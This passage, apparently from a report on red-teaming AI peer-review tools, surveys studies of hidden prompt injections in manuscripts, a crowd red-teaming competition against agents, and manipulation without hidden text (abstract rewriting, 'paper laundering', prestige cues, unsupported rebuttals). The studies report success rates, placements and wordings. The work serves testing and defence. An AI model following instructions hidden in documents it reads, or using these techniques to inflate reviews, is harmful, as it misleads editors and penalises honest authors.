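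| Type of planted error | Errors | Found by a single prompt | Found by the matching stage | Found in the full system's final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

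The full system's improvement over the single prompt was statistically significant for every criterion. But the system dropped some of the errors of significance it had found, which concern how the work compares with earlier research. The stage with the literature search caught 82 of the 154 errors of this kind, and the final reviews mentioned only 69, so at least 13 were lost while the system compiled and revised the review. Testers who saw only the final reviews might have tried to improve the search, even though some of the errors were lost in later stages.

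Two people independently examined a sample of 35 planted errors. They agreed that 22 were valid errors that a review should raise and that 9 were too minor, and they split on the other 4. For presentation and for significance they agreed on only 3 of 7, and the full system also scored lowest on these two criteria. Some of the errors the system missed may therefore be too minor for a good referee to raise, though the sample is too small to estimate how many.

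SPECS follows the method of *FLAWS*, which is stricter about the errors it plants. Xi and colleagues had two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, extract the main claims of ICML 2025 papers and write an error that undermined each claim. They then removed easy errors, including any that a fresh session of the model that wrote them could find. This left 713 paper-error pairs from more than 13,000 generated errors. Human checkers examined 59 errors from each model and judged 97% of GPT-5's and 90% of Gemini's valid.

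The reviewing models had to list up to ten passages they thought were wrong. Xi and colleagues capped the length of each passage so that a model could not succeed by marking the whole paper. GPT-5 did best, locating 39.1% of the errors. This result can't be directly compared with AAAI's 63.9%, because *FLAWS* filtered out the easy errors and SPECS did not.

Litvak's results suggest that AI review tools have trouble noticing when something is missing from a paper. The first set of errors was so basic that current models found nearly all of them, and the test became hard only after Litvak began deleting text from the papers. In the final set of 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the disclosures about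 preregistration (fixing the analysis plan in public before collecting data) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and none of the systems flagged either omission.

These figures cover one field, and Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand. The test also did not count false alarms. The systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments, and GPT-5.5 made over 50 per paper in its best run. A tool that objects to everything will catch most planted errors, so testers should have experts check a sample of its other criticisms. They should also have the tool review the unaltered paper. If it makes the same complaint about that version, it has not detected the planted error.

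A missed error is a weakness even when nobody is attacking the tool. An honest mistake damages the literature as much as a deliberate error, and a committee member who reads a long technical review may assume that anything it does not mention is sound. People can also exploit a blind spot once they learn of it. For example, an author who discovers that tools rarely notice missing disclosures can leave out an awkward one. Unlike a hidden instruction, the omission adds nothing suspicious to the file.

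### What hundreds of attackers add

A small team can only try the attacks it thinks of, and a fixed set of known attacks soon becomes outdated because real attackers keep changing their methods. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* therefore recommends public competitions. CAISI is the part of NIST formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It helped analyse the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The security company Gray Swan hosted that competition, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it.

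Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent worked on an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email, and the attacker controlled one piece of outside text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action, which software verified, and its final message to the user gave no sign of that action, which a judge model assessed. The website showed each participant the models under random names so that a model's reputation would not attract or deter attackers.

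Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to break the models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The low success rates show why testers need to make many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, a team that makes 100 attempts has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of finding nothing, and might declare the model safe. With 1,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. Successes also kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants had not run out of ways to break the models when the competition ended.

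The attackers' skill mattered as well as their number. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five families each came from a single participant. A crowd may therefore be useful partly because it includes a few exceptional attackers whom an operator would not have known to hire. No in-house team attacked the same scenarios, so the competition can't show how much a crowd adds beyond what a few experts could find with the same budget.

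The same method of attack applies to review tools, because an instruction in an email and a hidden instruction in a manuscript are both indirect prompt injections, and both attackers need to stay unnoticed. The success rates are not comparable, though, because participants could see the whole conversation, knew which action to trigger and got immediate feedback. Authors who submitted to AAAI had none of these advantages. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off their protective filters, which a deployed tool might keep on.

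A competition to attack review tools would need different scoring from one to attack agents. An agent is unlikely to take the specified harmful action by chance, but review scores are noisy, so prizes for higher scores would partly reward luck. The organisers could rerun the tool on each winning entry and on the same paper without the attack, or they could instead reward entrants for stopping the tool from reporting a planted error.

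They would also have to limit the number of attempts. AAAI's system cost up to $1 per paper, so 272,000 attempts could cost as much as $272,000, nearly seven times the prize money in the agent competition. It would be cheaper to let participants attack a simplified version of the tool and run only the successful attacks through the full system.

One competition is not enough, because models and attacks both change. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan had held six rounds by August 2026 and added a bug bounty that pays for attacks on agent products already in use. An operator that changes the model behind its review tool has the same reason to test again.

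### Permission

Testers need the operator's permission to red-team a tool, and they also need permission from anyone whose unpublished work or time the test uses. It is simplest to work offline, with altered copies of public papers and a separate copy of the tool, so that no referee sees the results and no decision depends on them. Litvak used open-access papers with the most permissive licences available. Unpublished submissions are confidential, so testers who want to use them need the authors' consent and a model provider that does not keep the text. AAAI's agreement with OpenAI, for instance, prohibited any logging of the model's inputs or outputs.

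A test on live submissions can harm people who never agreed to it. If testers plant an attack in a real submission and it works, referees may waste time on a misleading review, and a weak paper may take the place of a better one. The NeurIPS experiment with AI-assisted referees involves no attacks, yet it requires consent from both referees and authors. The organisers also replace all identities in the logs with random strings. Participants can ask an institutional review board, the university committee that oversees research on people, about their rights. An attack on live submissions would need at least these protections and a reliable way to keep the manipulated reviews out of the decision.

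An ethics ruling on one part of a project does not cover the other parts. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025) records that the university's board found AAAI's study of review quality exempt from ethics review, under a category for surveys, interviews and observation. That ruling concerned a survey of people's opinions about the reviews and would not have authorised anyone to plant attacks in their papers.

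Hiding instructions in manuscripts was not red-teaming, although some authors who did it called it a test of referees who break the ban on AI. The venue had not agreed to it, and these authors stood to gain if it worked. The instructions became public because journalists found them, not because the authors reported a weakness. The authors also had no review of a clean copy for comparison, so they could not have learned much from a favourable review.

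Lin classes hiding instructions that serve the author's interests in a paper as a questionable research practice, a category of lesser offences than fabrication or plagiarism. In Lin's view, this breaches publication ethics whatever the author's motive, and whether or not the instructions work. An author who really wanted to test a venue's tool could send the organisers a clean and an attacked copy of an already published paper and ask them to run the tool on both.

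## Hidden instructions in the manuscript

Authors have already hidden instructions in real papers, including the 18 preprints from July 2025 that Lin analyses, so this is an obvious first attack for a red team to try. It is also easy to test, because the tester only has to add a passage to the file, without changing the science. In some published tests nearly every attacked paper got a better review, while in others the score barely moved. Most of these tests used instructions written by hand, like those in the preprints, rather than wording optimised by a computer search.

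### How the extra text reaches the model

A PDF stores text as strings of characters, with commands that a viewer uses to set how each string looks and where it goes on the page. Software that prepares a PDF for a language model usually extracts the characters, uses their positions to work out the reading order, and ignores most of their appearance. The extracted text can therefore include words that a human reader would never notice. The model receives these words in the same input as the rest of the paper and the operator's prompt, and may treat them as instructions.

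*IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes what typically happens when someone uploads a PDF to a commercial chatbot. Software extracts the text, cuts off the end of overlong documents, and removes headers, duplicated text and other apparent boilerplate. It divides the rest into short passages. When the user asks a question, the software picks the passages that best match it and gives only those to the model. Some systems read pictures of the pages instead, but text extraction is cheaper and more common.

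A hidden instruction can therefore fail in two ways. The software may drop it before the model receives it, or the model may receive it and not act on it:

success rate = P(instruction reaches the model) × P(model acts on it, once it arrives)

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier review system that cut long papers to fit the model's limit. A tester who hid an instruction at the end of a long paper might conclude that such a system resists manipulation, even though the model never received the instruction. An operator can rule this out by logging the exact text the model received. Outsiders testing a chatbot can only put the instruction in several positions and compare the results.

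### Tests in which the instructions usually worked

*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 trials on ChatGPT and Gemini, using NeurIPS and ICLR manuscripts published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. These rates don't show how often a rejection became an acceptance, though the study found that instructions could steer both a review's tone and its recommendation. Companies regularly replace the models behind their chatbots, so the results describe ChatGPT and Gemini as they were in early 2026 or before.

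*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden instructions could reverse chatbots' recommendations on 180 manuscripts in critical care and cardiology. In July and August 2025, the researchers uploaded a clean copy of each manuscript to four chatbots, which each recommended accepting or rejecting it. They then inserted a hidden instruction asking for the opposite recommendation and uploaded the file again. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). DeepSeek-V3 changed its recommendation in every case, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.8%, GPT-4 in 82.8% and Claude Opus 4 in 57.2%.

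Only a small part of that result concerns turning rejections into acceptances, which is what an author would want. The chatbots had accepted 643 of the 720 clean copies, so most of the instructions asked for a rejection. Of the 77 rejections, 58 (75%) became acceptances. That figure may be too high, because the researchers didn't have the clean copies reviewed a second time to measure how often decisions change by chance. The chatbots hardly agreed with one another about which papers to reject, so some of the first rejections may have been chance. Chance cannot explain the changes from acceptance to rejection, though. The chatbots rejected 11% of the clean copies, but when instructed to reject, they rejected 86% of the papers they had previously accepted.

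In a third round, the prompt told each chatbot to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript. The overall rate of change fell only to 76.8%, and Tomazini and colleagues conclude that a warning does not meaningfully help. Their results are more hopeful for the attack that authors would use. Among the 77 initial rejections, the number that became acceptances fell from 58 to 31. The sample is small and spread over four chatbots, but an operator has good reason to repeat the test with more rejected papers.

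Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, also measured whether hidden instructions made reviewers miss flaws. They took one urology paper, made versions with flaws in the methods, results or discussion, and had three small models review each version 30 times per condition. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, all several generations old by 2026. A hidden instruction raised the rate of acceptance recommendations from 0% to nearly 100%. The share of reviews that found all the planted flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%, and for flaws in the methods it fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. Random variation can hardly explain the rise in acceptances, since copies without the instruction received none. But the study used only one paper, and repeating the reviews 30 times can't show how the models would treat another.

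The wording of a hidden instruction matters a lot. Before writing their own attacks, Collu and colleagues tried an instruction that authors had hidden in real preprints. They put it into two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review each copy five times. The average score for one paper went from 8.3 to 8.7, and the other stayed at 8.0, though scores this high had little room to rise. The reviews also still listed weaknesses, although the instruction asked for none. The instructions that Collu and colleagues wrote themselves generally worked on GPT-4o. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, success depended heavily on fitting the instruction to the model family.

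The gap that Zhu and colleagues found between general and field-specific instructions also shows that wording matters. They tested GPT-5 mini, a model from August 2025, with an unusually strict prompt. It included an instruction to scrutinise weaknesses as carefully as strengths and a reference paper for every possible score, each chosen because all its human referees had agreed on that score. A tool that resists a general request for praise under such a strict prompt can therefore still fail against an instruction aimed at particular fields of the review form.

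### The Wharton study

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, provides the strongest evidence that models can resist hidden instructions. Published in April, it reports about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers from SSRN. The models graded each paper from 0 to 10 by adding up marks for purpose, structure, evidence, analysis and writing. Each paper had a clean copy and six attacked copies, one for each combination of instruction length (short or long) and position (beginning, middle or end). Each model graded each copy ten times.

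The attack raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, or about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed no effect large enough to matter in practice. But on the longer papers, long instructions at the beginning or in the middle raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points, while instructions at the end had no effect. Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

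The design makes the small effects credible. The researchers had clean copies graded repeatedly, so the comparison allowed for random variation, and they anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale, so the scores had room to rise. However, the study tested marking five criteria from a rubric, which differs from writing a review and recommending a decision. It also tested only simple instructions in plain text, and the researchers warn that more sophisticated ones could work better.

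The models almost never mentioned the instructions they resisted. The three newer model families did so in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was barely affected, did so in 0.1%. When Tomazini and colleagues warned the chatbots, however, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the hidden instruction in 61.1% of manuscripts and still changed its recommendation in 99.4%. A model's remarks about an attack are therefore a poor guide to whether the attack worked, so a red team has to compare scores and decisions.

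### Why the results disagree

Part of the explanation is that the studies tested different models. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, make this easier to see by giving 12 models the same 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers and the same blunt request for a positive review, placed at the start. They looked at the papers that each model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the request. The table shows eight of the models on the ICLR 2023 papers. Its last column multiplies the share of papers that scored below 8 without the request by the share of those that reached 8 with it.

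| Model | Version date | Below 8 when clean | Of these, score rose | Of these, reached 8 or more | All papers lifted to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 69.7% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 43.3% | 59.2% | 57.7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 78.7% | 10.2% | 8.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 88.0% | 8.0% | 4.9% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 26.3% | 76.0% | 70.9% | 19% |
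| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 29.5% | 73.3% | 69.4% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 28.4% | 73.6% | 71.3% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 52.7% | 13.3% | 7.6% | 4% |

OpenAI's models became far more resistant to hidden instructions between 2024 and 2026, but Google's Flash models did not improve over almost a year. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer model is safer. Size does not explain the pattern either, since the small models GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both resisted. The developer's training seems to matter more, although these studies can't show what the developers did differently.

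These rates partly reflect chance, because Li, Xiong and colleagues compared only one clean review of each paper with one attacked review. They also selected papers for their low clean scores, which could rise on a second review even without an attack (regression to the mean). They set the sampling temperature to 0, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. Some or all of the 8% for GPT-5.4 could be noise, but the 92% for GPT-4o mini is too high to be explained by chance.

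Their measure of softened criticism is harder to interpret. On the same papers, the number of negative remarks fell in 33% of GPT-5.4's reviews and 41% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, although neither model's scores moved much. It fell in only 21% of the reviews from GPT-4o mini, the most easily manipulated model in the table. The researchers attribute the reductions to the attack, but the number of negative remarks would also vary between two reviews of the same clean paper. That variation has to be measured before the figures can show that the attack had an effect.

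How often a hidden instruction raises the score depends on the papers, even for a single model. With the same instruction and rating scale, GPT-4o mini raised its score for 91.9% of the low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023 but only 25.8% of those from ICLR 2025. An operator therefore needs to test with papers like those its own venue receives.

The position of the instruction matters too, but the most effective position varies, so a red team that tests only one could easily miss a weakness. Torrielli and colleagues found that instructions near the start had more influence. Wanjura and colleagues found the same for Gemini 3 Pro and the opposite for GPT-4o mini. When Li, Xiong and colleagues moved the instruction in the ICLR 2023 papers, Gemini 3 Flash was most vulnerable to instructions at the end, which raised 91% of scores, compared with roughly three quarters at the start. Repeating the instruction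 made no consistent difference, and changing its wording mattered most.

The Wharton researchers found the large effects on Gemini 3 Pro in the longer of their two sets of papers, but the sets also differed in authorship and subject, so length may not be the cause. Ma and colleagues argue that longer documents may protect the model, because a hidden passage is more easily lost in a full manuscript than in a résumé.

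How testers access the model may also affect the results. Torrielli, Tomazini and their colleagues used chatbots, as a referee would. Li, Xiong and colleagues used APIs, which let software send text straight to a model. With a chatbot, the company's software controls how the file is processed and adds instructions that the tester can't see. The chatbot tests produced high success rates, but they mostly used older models, so the effect of the interface is hard to separate from that of the model. Testing one model both ways on the same papers would show how much the interface matters. For a venue that runs its own tool, testing the complete system is simpler.

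Finally, the studies counted different outcomes. A chatbot can follow 78% of hidden instructions while the average score rises only slightly, particularly if clean copies already score well. The choice of outcome can even change whether a model appears resistant. When Choi and colleagues used a stricter prompt, GPT-4o mini recommended minor revisions for all the attacked papers, and their scores rose significantly. It would still look resistant if judged by acceptances alone, because it recommended almost none.

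The studies suggest that by early 2026 a simple hidden instruction had little effect on the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a large effect on several of Google's and on many older or smaller models. The newest model tested was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, so the measured rates don't cover later releases. In October 2026, Teo and colleagues still reported "persistent vulnerabilities to adversarial manipulation" in automated review systems.

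### ICML's own hidden instructions

Laboratory tests don't show whether hidden text still works when real referees use chatbots in their own way. ICML's attempt to catch rule-breaking referees in 2026 provides some evidence. The organisers hid a request for particular phrases in manuscripts, a method they took from *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, by Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025).

The published counts look inconsistent because they refer to different things. The 795 reviews that Agarwal and colleagues flagged came from 506 referees. Of these, 398 were the nominated referees for papers still under consideration, and the other 108 were not. ICML rejected the 497 papers that had one of the 398 as their nominee, so some referees were nominees for more than one paper. ICML's announcement first described all 506 as nominees, which the organisers corrected on 26 March. Ma and colleagues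 cite the corrected figure of 398. Semafor reported that about 2% of authors were caught, but ICML's 2% is the share of submissions it rejected.

None of these numbers gives a success rate, because nobody knows how many referees uploaded a paper to a chatbot. The number of detections depends on three quantities:

detected reviews = reviews written with an uploaded PDF × share in which the model followed the instruction × share in which the phrases stayed in the submitted review

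If models followed the instruction 80% of the time, in line with ICML's own trials, and no referee edited the phrases out, 795 detections would imply about 990 reviews written from an uploaded file. If half the referees had reworded or deleted the phrases, the number would be about 1,990. The organisers' method was also public for almost the whole review period, so some referees probably avoided it. The often-quoted figure of 1% divides the detections by all the reviews at the conference, including those from referees who were allowed to use a model, so it doesn't show how common the practice was among referees who weren't.

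A controlled trial can measure a success rate because the researchers know how many files they uploaded. Ma and colleagues tested hidden instructions designed for organisers to use in 17,844 cases, across seven chatbot settings and papers from 12 venues. Instructions meant to make the chatbot refuse or display a warning worked in 76% of cases, and those meant to put a marker in the review worked in 84%. Like ICML's, these instructions did not ask for a better score, so the rates don't show how often an author's attack would succeed.

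ICML's result still matters for red teams because an author's instruction could take the same route as the hidden text. In at least 795 cases, that text passed from a PDF through a chatbot chosen by the referee and into a submitted review, and the referee did not remove it. False alarms are unlikely to have inflated this count, since the organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. The organisers detected a model in more than half of the reviews by each of 51 referees, so a few people accounted for a disproportionate share of the risk.

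### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS adopted a similar method later in 2026, and it caused more trouble. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the referee Sören Auer at first blamed a paper's authors for the hidden text. He sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents for reviewing, which made some of the text visible. He rejected the paper, the first of his eight, but later found hidden instructions in a second one and saw other researchers discussing them on Reddit. He then withdrew his objection.

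Auer caught the mistake because he had other papers to compare. A referee who had only one affected paper, or who had not seen the online discussion, might have let the rejection stand. The organising committee said it was telling every referee who reported an instruction not to penalise the paper, but this helps only when the referee reports it. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own submission.

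Critics also object to the distrust the method implies. Auer argued that a conference can't build a healthy reviewing culture by treating referees as suspects, and Atito thought the method would do little about the deeper problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared its method with NeurIPS, defended it as workable and said that researchers at ICML had overwhelmingly supported it. The two sides are partly addressing different issues, since support for catching careless referees doesn't make it harmless to put unexplained instructions in other people's papers.

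The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss its hidden instructions in detail because that would make them less effective, so no success rate is available. The case still shows red teams that finding a hidden instruction in a file does not establish who put it there. Before accusing an author, an editor needs to compare the file the author uploaded with the one the venue sent to referees.

### Instructions in published papers

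In November 2026, Retraction Watch reported two cases in which the problem came from the authors' own files. In one, the preprint contains an instruction that is missing from the journal version. Nick Brown found it by searching Google Scholar for typical injection wording, out of curiosity, and then searching the PDF itself.

The other is the retracted article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, and its hidden instruction did reach the published version. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the instruction was in the data availability statement. Readers noticed it, and a post about the paper spread on LinkedIn. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, announced the retraction on 19 November. According to its notice, the authors, five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed that they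 had put a hidden prompt in the revised manuscript.

A journal usually asks for revisions after the first referees have reported, so a check on the original submission would have missed an instruction added during revision. Operators need to test and screen every version that an AI tool might read, including its routine statements about data and funding.

Neither case shows that the attack worked, because neither account establishes that a referee used a chatbot on the paper or that an AI review affected the journal's decision. To find out whether the instruction could have helped the retracted paper, a tester would have to run the revised manuscript, with and without the instruction, through the chatbots referees used at the time, some of which may no longer be available.

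## Rewording, framing and figures: attacks without hidden text

Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding any instructions. They can reword the paper, argue with the review, or alter a figure too slightly for anyone to see. Stripping out hidden text doesn't stop these attacks.

An AI reviewer usually can't repeat an experiment or inspect the raw data, so it judges the research largely from the authors' description. In a model's training text, praise probably tends to accompany certain ways of writing, and the model can learn that association whether or not the science was good. Wang and colleagues describe two such biases from earlier research: models may favour prestigious authors and may mistake dense jargon and complex mathematics for rigour.

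Good prose and famous names influence human referees too. But referees differ, so a phrase that impresses one may irritate another. Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers make correlated errors, so a single rewriting strategy can raise scores from several models.

Rewording also leaves little evidence. A venue can look for a hidden instruction by comparing the text its software extracts with the page a person sees, but for a reworded abstract the two match. Venues also often allow rewording with AI. ICML's 2026 call for papers lets authors use language models to help them write and forbids only prompt injection. An editor who suspected manipulation would need to know why the author chose a particular sentence, which the submitted file doesn't show.

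### Rewriting only the abstract

The abstract-rewriting study by Li, Gal and colleagues used 80 rejected conference papers for its main results. People wrote 40 of them for ICLR 2025, and AI systems produced the other 40 for Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that accepts AI-generated papers and uses AI reviewers. A language model reworded each abstract over five rounds, keeping the version that an AI reviewer scored highest. The rest of each paper stayed the same.

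The researchers tried restating the abstract in different words, writing a new abstract from a summary of the whole paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. Writing a new abstract worked best on both reviewer models, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, though by a smaller margin on Gemini.

With the best of the three strategies for each paper, the attack succeeded on 38% of papers, as discussed earlier, and on more than 50% of those the AI reviewer had at first rejected. Successful attacks raised scores by an average of 1.31 points on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 on GPT 5.4 Mini. In one example, a restated abstract raised a paper's score from 3 (reject) to 6 (borderline accept), and the new review listed fewer weaknesses although the experiments hadn't changed.

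Successful attacks with the first two strategies also made repeated reviews of the same paper agree more closely. An operator who treats agreement among AI reviews as a sign of reliability might therefore trust the inflated score more than the original.

Attacks developed on one model or prompt often worked on others, including the larger models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The success rate generally fell, but the average gain among successful attacks stayed about the same. However, with only eight reviews of each version, a small rise is rarely statistically significant and so rarely counts as a success. The average gain among successes will therefore look large even when an attack has become weaker.

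The evidence from journals is thin. Li and colleagues tried the new-abstract strategy on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications* and reported that it succeeded on four (20%) with Gemini 3 Flash and one (5%) with GPT 5.4 Mini. A test at the 5% significance level can produce about one false success in 20 papers, so the GPT result is no better than chance. They suggest that the attack worked less well because the abstract made up only 1.5% of these longer papers, compared with 3.5% of the conference papers. However, the journal papers had also passed peer review, and the AI reviewer used a different rubric for them, so length may not be the reason.

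The check that the rewording preserved the content was also limited. For restated abstracts, the model that did the rewording also judged whether each restatement meant the same as the original, and the researchers discarded those that failed. They describe no such check for the new abstracts, which were the most successful strategy. For those, they relied on telling the model to stay consistent with the summary, which another model had written. The rest of the paper was unchanged, but the new abstract could still misdescribe the experiments. The prompt also asked for a clearer and more persuasive abstract, so some of the gain may reflect better writing.

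Li and colleagues say that inflated AI reviews could shift some editors' recommendations from rejection towards acceptance, but they report no experiment on human decisions. To test this, researchers could give area chairs the same paper and human reviews, plus an AI review of either the clean or the attacked copy, chosen at random. Some committee members in AAAI's survey said an AI review had changed their evaluation, so inflated reviews could plausibly affect decisions, but the survey did not test this.

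### Paper laundering

Baumann and colleagues tested a simpler attack, which they call paper laundering, that rewrites the whole paper. They gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, and asked for a version that would score higher. The model rewrote the paper once, without searching through alternatives, and no human checked the result. This cost about $0.25 per paper.

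The experiment used 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and tested 24 conditions, combining four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across all conditions, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition. Regression to the mean can't explain the average gain, because the researchers chose papers at random and not for their low scores.

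The gain of 0.45 would not necessarily change many decisions, because the AI reviewers' average scores were already above the acceptance threshold. Before laundering, the GPT reviewers gave papers an average of 7.3 and the Claude reviewer 6.1, on a scale where 6 is just above the threshold. Human referees gave an average of 4.3. The gain matters most for a tool that scores more strictly or ranks papers against one another.

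GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. The researchers see this as consistent with earlier findings that models favor text from their own model family. But both rewriting models came from OpenAI, so the difference could also mean that Claude was harder to influence in general. A red team could test this by having a Claude model rewrite the same papers.

The study's description of the rewrites as cosmetic is harder to justify. The printed prompt instructed the model to address every weakness in the AI review and to add missing content and citations. The model couldn't run new experiments, so it could respond to a request for more evidence only by explaining existing results better, softening a claim, or making something up. Another prompt instructed the rewriting model to try to jailbreak the reviewer, so six of the 24 conditions involved more than ordinary rewriting.

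Baumann and colleagues counted words and found that laundered papers contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust". They also found some more substantial edits, most of which they judged to be invented material, such as interpretations that the experiments didn't support. They nevertheless attribute the higher scores to style rather than to scientific improvement. The word counts show that the style changed, but not that this raised the scores. The gain could also have come from useful clarifications or from the invented interpretations.

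These possibilities need different fixes. If invented interpretations raise the score, the tool is failing to check claims against results. If emphatic wording raises it, the tool is too sensitive to tone. To find out which edits raise the score, a red team could undo one kind at a time and have the tool review the paper again.

Laundering also made the abstracts and introductions of different papers more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 means identical. If many authors adopted the practice, papers could converge on whatever style the AI reviewer rewards.

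### Prestige, tone, rebuttals and background reading

Wang and colleagues ran four probes that each changed one feature of a paper, whereas wholesale rewriting changes many at once. They used their 100 ICLR 2025 papers and two reviewer models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1. The table shows the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the researchers changed | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
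| Said the paper came from a leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Said it came from a lesser-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Made the key claims more cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Reworded the key claims neutrally | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Made the key claims bolder | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Answered the review confidently, without evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |
| Supplied favourable summaries of the research field | +0.16 | +0.03 (not significant) |
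| Supplied unfavourable summaries of the field | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.31 |

The prestige probe reveals a bias, but an author couldn't carry it out as tested, because the researchers put the sentence about the paper's origin in the system prompt, which only the operator controls. An author would have to suggest a prestigious origin inside the manuscript, for example by referring to the supposed authors' earlier work, and the model might give that less weight. The larger effect was the penalty for a lesser-known institution, which could harm honest authors if a tool sees their affiliations. An operator can largely prevent this by removing names and institutions before the model reads the paper.

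No change in tone raised scores above the original's. Cautious claims lowered them, and bold claims lowered them slightly. Wang and colleagues describe the bold versions as scoring almost the same as the originals, although their table marks both drops as statistically significant. An author whose claims already match the evidence apparently gains nothing by inflating them. The probe doesn't show whether an unusually cautious author would gain by removing some of the hedging.

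A lower score for cautious wording isn't always a mistake, either. A paper that says its method "may" improve accuracy claims less than one that says it does. If the evidence clearly supports the stronger claim, a good referee might find the weaker version confusing. But papers in the laundering experiment gained hedging words and still scored higher, so hedging evidently doesn't determine the score by itself. Its effect may depend on which claims the author qualifies.

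The rebuttal probe produced the largest gains. After the AI reviewer had criticised a paper, the researchers replied with a confident defence that contained no new evidence. The article's main text says that 81% of scores rose, while a figure caption says 89%. No score fell, so either share would be hard to explain by chance. The comparison doesn't show what caused the rise, because a model might raise its score after any reply from an author, or whenever someone asks it to reconsider. Testers could add a polite reply with no argument and a reply with real evidence, and a sound reviewer should respond only to the evidence.

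This attack works only if the tool reads rebuttals and can change its score, so it could not have affected AAAI's review model.

The last probe imitated an attack on a tool that looks up related work. The researchers gave each model summaries that presented the paper's field as either flourishing or stagnant. The effects were small, and the two models reacted to different versions. The probe tested only what happens once slanted summaries reach the model. A real attacker would first have to get them into the database and have the tool retrieve them for the right paper. AAAI's restriction to published papers makes both steps harder.

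### Typos, synonyms and borrowed styles

*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had tested much smaller edits a year earlier, adapting five existing attacks on language software. Two introduced typing errors or changed punctuation, two replaced words with near-synonyms, and one changed the style of whole sentences. The reviewers were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

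A paper is too long for a program to try changing every word. Lin and colleagues therefore had the model review the clean paper first, and looked for passages whose wording reappeared in the review. They assumed these passages had influenced the review most, and concentrated the edits there.

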